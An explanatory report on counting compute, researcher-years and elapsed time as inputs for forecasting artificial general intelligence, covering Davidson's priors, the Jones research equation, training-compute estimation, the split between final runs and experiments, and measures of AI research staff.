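# Compute, Researcher-Years and Elapsed Time as Measures of Progress Toward General AI

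## What are the inputs to AI research, and why count them?

The inputs to artificial intelligence (AI) research are computation, researchers' work and calendar time. Its output is what the research achieves, such as a cheaper way to train a model or a program that writes working software. Inputs can grow without producing any output, as when a laboratory doubles its staff and its electricity bill but finds nothing new that year. But inputs are fairly easy to count, so forecasters have used them to judge how far AI research still is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is much harder to measure.

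AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. This definition follows Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy. It includes a collection of narrow programs that together cover the tasks, but excludes a program that matches a good lawyer at a thousand times the fee. Surveys of experts commonly ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains, requires AI to match an ordinary worker in most occupations. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard. A predicted date for one of these milestones does not necessarily apply to the others.

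### Three inputs and some measures of output

Compute is the amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point, so adding up ten prices on a restaurant bill takes nine FLOP. By the estimate Davidson uses, training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took around 3 × 10^23 FLOP (a three followed by 23 zeros). FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures a machine's speed.

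A researcher-year is one year of work by one researcher. Four researchers who each spend three months on a paper put in one researcher-year in total.

Elapsed time is the number of calendar years since the field began, which most people date to the Dartmouth conference in 1956. It is a separate input because some work can't be sped up by adding people, just as bread dough rises no faster with a second baker.

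Outputs can be measured too, and three measures are common. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to train a model to a fixed level of performance, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, using as its fixed level the accuracy with which GPT-2, a 2019 model, predicted text.

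The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for a model's general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI computes it from results on 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder ones. The third measure, the time horizon, comes from the evaluation group METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

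### Why anyone would count inputs

Counting inputs is an indirect way to measure progress when what matters is the output. Davidson grants that a better method exists when people can tell what fraction of the way to a goal they have come. They can measure that fraction at two dates, calculate the rate of progress and extrapolate. This works well for the number of transistors on a chip, which has risen fairly steadily towards any given threshold. But for AGI, there is no agreed fraction to measure.

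Researchers have tried to measure how close AI is to general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* divides general intelligence into ten domains, borrowed from a theory of human cognition, and adapts human psychological tests to each. It scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. However, a score of 57% does not show how much work the other 43% will take, and the missing part includes some of the weakest abilities, above all the long-term storage of memories. The field has not settled on this scale either. Half a year later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), from Google DeepMind, still found it hard to know how close AGI was because it was unclear how to measure general intelligence, and proposed its own framework.

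The ECI and the time horizon avoid the word AGI but have a related problem. The paper behind the ECI, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), fits models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties to one numerical scale, which has no natural zero, no top and no score that marks AGI. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and warns that scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other. When the index came out, five points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon, so a model that gained ten points could do tasks about four times as long. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that nobody can say whether the ten points or the fourfold increase describes how much better the model got, because such scores rank models fairly well but don't show how large the gaps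 between them are.

Inputs avoid this problem because their units don't change. An addition in 1956 was the same operation as it is now, and a researcher-year was the same amount of time, though researchers may not have been equally good. A single series can therefore run from the Dartmouth conference to the present, whereas METR's time horizons begin with models from 2019.

Researchers can also project inputs forward, since budgets, chip prices and the size of a profession tend to change with some regularity. These projections can still vary widely. For the cost of the most expensive training run by 2036, Davidson used a cautious assumption of $100 million and an aggressive one of $100 billion, but everyone will be able to check these guesses in 2036. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts hundreds of billions of dollars in data-centre investments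 announced by AI companies, and interprets them as a bet that computing power will continue to matter.

### The person in isolation since 1956

Davidson's study is based on a thought experiment in which someone went into isolation in 1956 and has since received one letter a year. Each letter lists the inputs to AI research, such as researcher-years and compute, but the only result it reports is that AGI has not arrived. What probability should this person assign, in 2021, to AGI arriving by some later year?

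The person may use ordinary background knowledge, such as that a serious scientific field set out in 1956 with the explicit aim of building AGI, that science has produced many powerful technologies over the last few centuries, and that most relevant experts regard AGI as feasible in principle. Davidson rules out everything about the content of AI research: what the programs can do, how they compare with people or with brains, how much compute AGI might need, and what AI researchers expect. The letter for 2020 would have mentioned a training run of record size that cost about $4.6 million, but not that the resulting model could write a passable essay.

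The purpose of leaving out so much evidence is to find a reasonable starting probability before considering particular machines, and then adjust it up or down for what one knows about them. Davidson's central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson concedes that for some people the excluded evidence is the most important, and their case has grown stronger since 2021 because there is now much more of it. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

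Input counts also give some evidence about past results, because money and people flow into a field partly when its results impress investors and students. A reader of the annual letters who saw the number of researchers shoot up could therefore infer that something had gone well. Davidson notes that the models leave this out and treat a surge of researchers only as more effort, never as a sign that the earlier effort succeeded. A forecast that ignores this may be too low after a boom.

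### The assumption of a stable rate

To turn the letters into a probability, the isolated person needs a rule that connects effort with success. Davidson adopts the rule that more input brings AGI nearer at a roughly stable rate, and any inference from inputs needs some form of this rule.

"Stable" here could mean that every researcher-year carries the same chance of success, whether it is the field's hundredth or its millionth. It could also mean that every 1% increase in total researcher-years carries the same chance, so that going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as much as going from 100,000 to 101,000. Davidson prefers the second reading, arguing that nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI will require.

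Taken literally, the assumption is false, and Davidson calls it unrealistic. If AGI needs ten discoveries, each building on the one before, the chance of success is almost zero in the first years and much higher once nine have been made. Davidson compared a model of this kind with the simple one, setting both to give the same probability of AGI within the first hundred years of research. After about fifty years, their estimates of the chance of success in the coming year were within a factor of two of each other. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on the stepwise model having no information about how many steps are done, except that the last one is not, so just one might remain. Someone with good reason to think that six remain would get a much lower probability.

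### The Jones equation

The preference for percentages has a source in the economics of growth. Growth models of the early 1990s implied that more researchers should mean faster growth. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, showed that the records of the industrialised economies contradicted this, and proposed a modified model. At its centre is an equation for research that forecasters have since borrowed for AI:

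dA/dt = δ L A^φ

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it rises in a year, L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ (delta) sets the scale. The year's new technology equals the number of researchers times what each can produce. That output per researcher depends, through the exponent φ (phi), on how much people have already found.

*Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) illustrates both directions of this dependence. When φ is above zero, past discoveries make researchers more productive, as if they were standing on the shoulders of their predecessors. When φ is below zero, each discovery makes the next one harder, as each catch does in a pond stocked with 100 fish.

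A small example, with 100 researchers, a starting level of A = 1 and δ = 0.001, shows how much growth depends on φ. In the first year the researchers add 0.001 × 100 × 1 = 0.1, which is growth of 10%, and φ has no effect because 1 raised to any power is 1. Some time later, A has reached 4 and the same 100 researchers are still working.

| φ | New technology per year at A = 4 | Growth rate | Researchers needed to restore 10% growth |
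|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.025 | 0.6% | 1,600 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.5% | 400 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5% | 200 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 10% | 100 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 20% | 50 |

In the row for φ = 0.5, each researcher produces twice as much as a researcher did at the start, but the growth rate has halved because the technology to be improved is four times as large. For any φ below 1, a field has to keep hiring to maintain steady percentage growth. Growth speeds up even with a fixed staff if φ is above 1, a possibility that has become important now that AI systems take part in AI research.

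Data from other technologies suggest values of φ below 1. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reviews evidence on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The doublings continued for some forty years from 1971, but by the end each took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. That corresponds to a φ of roughly 0.8. For the American economy as a whole, Jones gets about −2, and a negative value means that past discoveries make new ones harder to find. Because φ varies so much between fields, an estimate for chips or farming does not settle its value for AI.

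Davidson's argument only requires φ to be constant and below 1. Dividing both sides of the equation by A^φ and summing over all the years since research began shows that A^(1−φ) grows in proportion to R, the total number of researcher-years so far. A is then proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), which means it has a constant elasticity of 1/(1−φ) with respect to R. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Because this one is constant, a given percentage increase in total research raises the level of technology by the same percentage whether it happens early or late. If φ is 0.5, the elasticity is 2, so doubling all the research ever done quadruples the level of technology. If φ is −1, the elasticity is one half, and the same doubling raises the level by only about 41%.

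The remaining step, from A to AGI, is the weaker one. Davidson assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same chance of producing AGI. The obvious alternative is that each equal absolute rise has the same chance, which would make each successive 1% rise more likely to succeed. Davidson rejects this because impressive breakthroughs do not seem to become more frequent with each successive 1% improvement in technology. That is an impression about research in general, and we cannot test it with data on AGI because AGI does not exist yet.

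Davidson uses A for the level of AI technology, which has no unit and no instrument to measure it. Cunningham and colleagues use A for algorithmic efficiency instead, which makes the left-hand side of the equation measurable. This narrows the claim, because what a model can do depends on training compute as well as on efficient algorithms.

To include compute, Davidson writes a second version of the equation, which replaces the number of researchers with the growth rate of the largest amount of compute ever used to develop a single AI system. Davidson thinks the total compute used in AI research so far would be a better measure, but it is harder to estimate and forecast.

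## How is compute measured, and which compute should count?

The largest training run, which Davidson's second equation relies on, is easier for outsiders to measure than total research compute. The developer may publish the size of the released model, or satellite images of a data centre may show roughly how many chips it holds. Outsiders usually have no such evidence about the experiments that came before the run.

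### Estimating one training run

One way to estimate a run's FLOP starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. This gives the formula

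training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for these only the parameters in use count.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the chips' average speed as a fraction of their peak speed. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

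We can do both calculations for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its larger model has 32 billion parameters, and the developers trained it on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5.5 × 10^12) gives about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, three to four times the figure for GPT-3.

On the hardware side, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that pre-training, the long main stage of training, took about 1.05 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip, here Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Running at peak speed the whole time, the chips would have performed 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of peak speed on the H800, a version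 of the H100 with slower memory and connections. Applying that range here gives 0.6 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the two methods agree exactly if the chips averaged 28% of peak speed.

The estimate is accurate to within about a factor of two when a developer publishes this much, but it is much less accurate for secretive companies. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-4o at between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the video model Sora Turbo at between 10^24 and 10^26, with a one-in-five chance that the true figure lay outside each range. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- or fivefold a year, so the fivefold range for GPT-4o equals about a year of growth, which forecasters can tolerate. The hundredfold range for Sora Turbo equals about three years.

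### Final runs, experiments and everything else

Developers use experimental compute before a final training run to try out ideas at smaller scales, compare mixtures of training data, and train some models that they never release. Inference compute runs trained models, both for customers and for researchers who use a model as an assistant. Cunningham and colleagues treat training, experimental and inference compute as separate inputs because training compute raises a model's abilities directly, while experimental compute and research inference help people find better algorithms. One of the biggest unknowns they ask AI companies to clear up is how research budgets are divided among these inputs.

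The best-known estimate of how spending divides between training and research compute is Epoch AI's, for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports put that year's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI's accounts spread the research cost over several years, so the $1 billion was only one year's share. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and doubled it to $2 billion, which brought the total to $5 billion.

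Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, it estimated the FLOP and converted them into dollars. These estimates total about $500 million, so about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to something other than the final runs.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the rough inputs to this estimate. If all three figures for GPT-4.5 were at the top of their ranges, that run would have cost $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. If Epoch AI had not doubled the research figure, the final runs' share of the total would rise only from about 10% to 12%. A bigger weakness is that the spending figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last months of that year are projections.

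A single company in a single year might also be unusual, so Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Olmo 3's compute doesn't need to be estimated from spending, because Morrison and colleagues had measurements of the GPU-hours.

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share used by final runs |
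|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Development of Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |

The MiniMax figure is the least certain of the four. About 40% of the company's estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding MiniMax's video models lowers the share to about 12%, but that is too low because Denain and Wu could not also remove the experiments behind those models from the total.

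In the Olmo 3 project, 82.2% of compute went to development, which includes failed runs and searches for good settings. The development share was lowest in pre-training, at 68.5%, because the final run was so large, and it was above 90% in every later stage. In an earlier study of simpler models, Morrison and other colleagues had found a development share of about 50%. In the later study, Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages, since a model now goes through at least six and each needs its own experiments.

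Most of these shares measure spending, and shares of FLOP would differ. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between jobs. If final runs achieved 35% of peak speed and experiments 15%, a final run that took 10% of the spending would account for 21% of the FLOP. Morrison and colleagues mention the same inefficiency but conclude that the gap between development and final runs would be even larger in FLOP, which seems backwards.

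Another approach is to estimate how much compute individual discoveries needed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the FLOP spent on developing each. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. The largest training runs grew at least twice as fast, so the experiments behind a typical discovery may have become smaller relative to the models they improve.

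### How the choice changes a forecast

Leaving out 80% or 90% of research compute would not change Davidson's forecast if that share stayed constant, because the equation behind the forecast uses the growth rate of compute. If final runs always took 10% of the total, for example, compute for final runs and total research compute would grow by the same percentage each year.

Whether to count only final runs or all research compute matters when the final runs' share of the total changes. Suppose final runs take half of a developer's research compute at first and 18% a few years later, roughly the difference between the two studies by Morrison. If the final run has grown tenfold in that time, total research compute has grown 28-fold. Final-run compute has then doubled 3.3 times and total research compute 4.8 times. A forecaster who gives each doubling the same chance of producing AGI would count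 almost 50% more attempts by using the total. Extra attempts in the past count as failures and make AGI look further off, while extra attempts in the future make it look nearer.

In 2025, OpenAI's total spending on compute was growing about threefold a year, but GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception to a pattern in which each whole-numbered GPT used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. A measure based only on the company's largest training run would therefore have shown no growth between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

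The choice of which compute to count can also change how people explain past progress. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI research had sped up over the previous year, and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this extra compute is taken into account.

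*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the main training run because this fits the scaling laws, the observed regularities between a model's performance and the size of its pre-training run. It also saves regulators from measuring a model again each time someone adjusts it. These are good reasons to use the count for estimating how capable one model is likely to be, as laws that set thresholds in FLOP do. They are weaker for measuring how fast a whole field is advancing, since researchers find new methods through experiments, which this count leaves out.

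### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI found that the training compute of frontier models, the largest of their time, grew about four- to fivefold a year up to May 2024. The training compute of notable language models as a group grew faster, by as much as ninefold a year from 2017, but it started much lower. Growth for the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year after they caught up with the largest AI models of other kinds in mid-2020.

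The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown more slowly, by 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which puts it at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. Epoch AI later estimated around 20 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total will slow towards the same rate.

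These rates can't all persist. If the compute used in the largest runs grew 4.5-fold a year and the world's stock of chips grew 3.3-fold, the largest runs would need twice as large a share of that stock about every two years, unless they ran for longer.

The stock of chips is also a poor measure of research compute, because most chips are not used for AI research at the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, including the compute it used to serve customers. The number of chips a developer owns is also a poor measure of the compute it uses, because some developers rent most of their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore describes a method for estimating how much compute each of five large developers uses, regardless of who owns it.

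Individual companies' spending on compute is also growing quickly. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But these totals include both research and serving customers, so they may rise because a product is popular.

Estimates of training compute are weak for individual models released since 2024. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, training data size or training duration for several of their most demanding models. Both estimation methods need these numbers. Stanford HAI still concludes that training compute has kept rising, on the grounds that outsiders can estimate it independently.

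Where Epoch AI can't use either method, it infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, by comparing it with models whose compute is known. This may be a reasonable guess about one model, but such estimates can't be used to test whether compute predicts ability, because they are themselves based on measured ability.

### Accounts from inside the companies

Developers could settle much of this by publishing their own figures, and Anthropic published some in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things the public should be able to follow, one of which is how compute is allocated. The news site EconoTimes summarised the company's figures for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute that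 week, and research driven by AI took about 12%.

Both figures are shares of an unstated total, so they can't be converted to FLOP, and neither separates final runs from experiments. They also cover only one week, and the shares would probably shift when a large training run began or ended. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety research's share of compute doesn't directly show how much effort goes into it. For example, fifty people might study a model's behaviour for a year with less compute than a colleague uses in a week of test runs.

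Two months later, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed a much more detailed system in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. It would let outsiders check whether companies are keeping to an agreement to slow down by moving compute away from making AI more capable. Each company would keep a database of all its GPU-hours, with an entry for every job. An entry for a research job would record its owner, which chips it used and when, its code and data, and any AI agent that had started it.

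The company would then convert its different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sort the jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities. Any job that improves them, even as a side effect, would count as capabilities work. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish each category's share of compute, along with its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category. An independent auditor would check the result.

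In a hypothetical disclosure, a company reports using 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers, with 7% idle. With real figures like these and the size of each company's chip fleet, forecasters could approximate the total research compute that Davidson wanted to use.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic system would be robust enough on its own. A company could run research on chips outside the database or describe capabilities work as something else, and even an honest company would find it hard to define what counts as capabilities work. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to cheat, though no company has tested that figure.

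### Compute that is hard to count

Even complete records would leave some cases awkward to measure, such as training runs that use different number formats. A chip can work with 16-bit numbers or with shorter, less precise 8-bit numbers, and a single operation on either counts as one FLOP, so a FLOP is not quite a constant unit. Denain and Wu take the H800's peak speed as 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit format and 1.513 × 10^15 in the 8-bit one. At equal utilisation, an hour on the same chip therefore counts as 53% more compute in the 8-bit format. The formula based on parameters and tokens gives the same answer for both formats, so its estimates can differ from those based on chip time when developers switch formats.

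Counting GPU-hours avoids this problem, but an hour on one type of chip does not provide the same amount of compute as an hour on another. Any total in H100-equivalents depends on the conversion ratios, which is why Dean and Larsen want companies to publish them.

Compute is harder to account for in reinforcement learning. In this stage, which follows pre-training, the model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Producing the attempts takes most of the compute. For the reasoning version of the larger Olmo 3 model, Morrison and colleagues report that attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Generating them took about eight times as long as the training step that followed, and the chips reserved for training were idle about 75% of the time.

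The factor of 6 does not fit this kind of work. Generating a token takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter, and the other 4 apply only to tokens that the model then learns from. An outsider would also need to know how many tokens the model generated, which can't be worked out from its size or its original training text. Estimating from the hardware is difficult too, because utilisation is low and uncertain. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix, a difference that could change an estimate by a factor of about three.

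Researchers also disagree about how to classify reinforcement learning compute. Denain and Wu include it in the final training run, but Dean and Larsen classify the part used to generate attempts as internal inference, because the chips are running a model without adjusting it. The same GPU-hours could therefore be counted as training compute in one account and inference compute in another.

The compute used after pre-training is no longer small. In the Olmo 3 project, reinforcement learning used about 1.4 million GPU-hours, including experiments, or 17% of the total. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques applied after pre-training, so counting only pre-training compute misses a growing part of what improves models. But Epoch AI points out that different training techniques give different amounts of capability for the same compute, so two models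 with equal total compute may have quite different abilities.

Synthetic data is text that one model generates for training another. The Olmo 3 team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips in the Frontier supercomputer to produce its synthetic data. Morrison and colleagues list these hours separately because they are not comparable with H100 hours. If the two kinds of hours were equivalent, including the AMD hours would lower the final runs' share of all the compute from 17.8% to about 11%. Compute used to generate synthetic data is hard to classify as training or experimental, since a developer can use the same text to train many models, including some it never releases.

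A developer can also train a model on the answers of a competitor's model, which is called distillation. The new model's total then excludes the compute that went into the competitor's model. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude in this way. Denain and Wu note that this would fit MiniMax's relatively high share for final runs, because a company that copies what works can skip some experiments.

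If companies that distilled a competitor's model added its training compute to their own totals, ten companies that copied one model would count its training run ten times. Distillation mainly distorts comparisons between companies, by making the imitators look unusually efficient. It does less harm to a forecast based on the largest training run in the world, because if the copied model's run was the largest, the forecast already counts it.

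## How are AI researchers counted?

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers. Davidson wanted the average growth rate of their number, ideally adjusted for their quality, but found no source that reported it. Some sources gave the number of researchers at one date, and others the growth in papers or conference attendance. Estimates based on these sources ranged from 3% to 21% a year. Davidson chose about 11%, because an earlier edition of Stanford's AI Index had found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by an average of 11.4% a year over twenty years.

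With Davidson's other central assumptions unchanged, raising the assumed growth in the number of AI researchers from 3% to 21% a year raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 3.2% to 11%.

### Papers, authors and conferences

Papers are easy to count, and the records go back decades. Stanford HAI counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. That is average growth of about 9% a year, though growth had slowed to 6.3% by the last year. The number of papers grows at the same rate as the number of researchers only if output per researcher stays constant. For example, if papers grow by 11% a year and output per researcher grows by 3%, the number of researchers grows by just under 8%.

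Paper counts also miss research that companies don't publish, and this gap is now large. Companies accounted for 11.5% of AI publications in 2024 but produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025. They published 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 but only six in 2024. A researcher who leaves a university for a company and stops publishing drops out of the count while doing the same kind of work.

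Counting authors instead of papers keeps the total from rising just because each person writes more. Stanford HAI publishes figures from the data company Zeki, which identifies people by visible output such as research papers and new models. In 2025 Zeki found about 220,000 AI authors and inventors in the United States, and the figures for all 21 countries listed add up to about 520,000. The list excludes China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country.

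Attendance at the 16 AI conferences that Stanford HAI tracks reached about 101,000 in 2025. This total counts a person once for each conference they attended, and it also depends on whether the conferences are online. Attendance at ICML, one of the largest, rose sharply in 2021, probably because the conference was online that year. A forecaster who used attendance to estimate the number of researchers would have recorded an increase of thousands, followed by a decrease.

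### Staff at the leading laboratories

Estimates for the leading AI companies show much faster growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at these companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Headcounts from the market-data firm PitchBook, used by Whitfill and Wu (2025) in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, imply a similar rate for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024.

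The estimates for single companies are less consistent. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts staff growth at 2-fold a year for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for DeepMind. Epoch AI's headcounts, which come from press reports, give 1.7-fold for OpenAI and 3-fold for Anthropic. Since the end of 2023, market-research firms have put OpenAI's staff at about twice the number in the press. The post can't explain the discrepancy because the firms don't publish their methods, but it mentions that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has cautioned against the higher numbers.

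It is also unclear who belongs in these headcounts. Epoch AI's *AI companies* dataset is meant to cover full-time, permanent staff, which leaves out part-time contractors who prepare training data. For Google, it includes only the main AI division. Epoch AI warns that the figures may not be consistent across companies.

The larger problem is that PitchBook's figures don't separate research and engineering staff from people who work on operations and products. Whitfill and Wu point out that this isn't a problem if the ratio between the two groups stays the same. But Epoch AI's *AI lab job postings* found that the increase in openings was concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI in their own companies. These openings may not be filled, but if they are, the ratio will change. Suppose a company doubles its staff from 1,000 to 2,000 while the share who do research falls from 60%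 to 40%. The number of researchers grows only from 600 to 800, or by 33%.

### Why the growth rates differ so much

| What is counted | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2013 to 2024 | 9% | Stanford HAI |
| Peer-reviewed AI papers, over twenty years | 11% | Davidson |
| DeepMind staff | 40% | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
| OpenAI staff | 70% to 100% | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |
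| Anthropic staff | 140% to 200% | *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* |

These figures can all be roughly right because they describe different populations. Suppose a field has 100,000 researchers in universities and ordinary companies and another 1,000 in a few leading laboratories. If the first group grows by 5% in a year and the second triples, the total rises from 101,000 to 108,000, or by about 7%. A count of the laboratories alone would show growth of 200%, which would be hardly noticeable in a count of the whole field.

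By the fourth year, though, the laboratories in this example employ 81,000 people and the whole field is growing by 42% a year. Real laboratories would have trouble keeping this up because they would have to hire many of their new staff from the rest of the field. Hiring a researcher from a university increases a laboratory's headcount without increasing the field's.

The right population to count depends on where progress comes from. If a few companies make nearly all the advances that bring AGI closer, their staff is the better measure, and Davidson's 11% is far too low for recent years. If the companies mostly apply ideas from a much larger community, the slower figure is better. The companies' share of notable models favours the first view, but a model can depend on many ideas published elsewhere.

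### Spending divided by wages

Economists often estimate research effort from spending instead of counting researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) divides spending on research and development by the wage of a skilled worker to get the "effective number of researchers". If an industry spends $100 million a year on research and a skilled worker earns $100,000 a year, it has 1,000 effective researchers. If its spending later rises to $300 million and the wage to $150,000, it has 2,000.

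Research spending divided by a standard scientist's wage gives a number of effective researchers. This method works for industries that publish their spending but not their staff lists. It roughly adjusts for quality, since a scientist who earns twice the standard wage counts as two effective researchers. The method also counts equipment, so a $1 million microscope adds as many effective researchers as ten scientists paid $100,000 each.

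Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law. The effective number of researchers behind it rose 18-fold over some forty years, or about 7% a year, while chip density kept growing at about 41% a year. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, so productivity fell to one eighteenth of its earlier level, halving roughly every ten years. If 1,000 effective researchers had been enough to double chip density in the early 1970s, the doubling would have taken them two years, or 2,000 researcher-years. A doubling at the end of the period would have taken 36,000 researcher-years.

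These figures come from spending, so they don't mean that 18 times as many people were working. If the machinery for chip research became more expensive relative to wages, the number of effective researchers would rise without any new hires.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary from an economics think tank, raises a different objection. It counts 25 doublings in chip density since the early 1970s, which made chips about 32 million times as dense, and considers it unsurprising that going from 32 million to 64 million takes more people than going from one to two. Even with 25 times as many researchers, the commentary's figure, each one added more than a million times as much density as a researcher in the 1970s did. Whether ideas have become harder to find therefore depends on whether one measures progress in percentages or in absolute amounts. Bloom and colleagues use percentages,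 as Davidson does for AGI.

Davidson also uses this research to set a benchmark for how fast an ordinary field should be expected to grow. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. AI's 11% is well above that, which is why counting researcher-years gives a higher probability of AGI than counting calendar years. But the 11% is based on papers and the 4.3% on spending and wages, so the gap may be partly due to the difference in method. With a benchmark of 8.6%, the high end for individual fields, Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from about 8% to 5.1%.

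The effective-researchers measure would be difficult to apply to AI, mainly because so much of the spending goes on chips. OpenAI's research compute cost about $5 billion in 2024. At an assumed $1 million a year per researcher, that compute alone would count as 5,000 effective researchers. If the price of computation halved while the budget stayed the same, the company could run twice as many experiments, but the measure would not change.

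Cunningham and colleagues note that no ready-made price index suits AI research, because compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't. They suggest measuring each input's growth separately and averaging the growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. Researchers' pay would still have a substantial weight, since by one estimate they cite it makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model.

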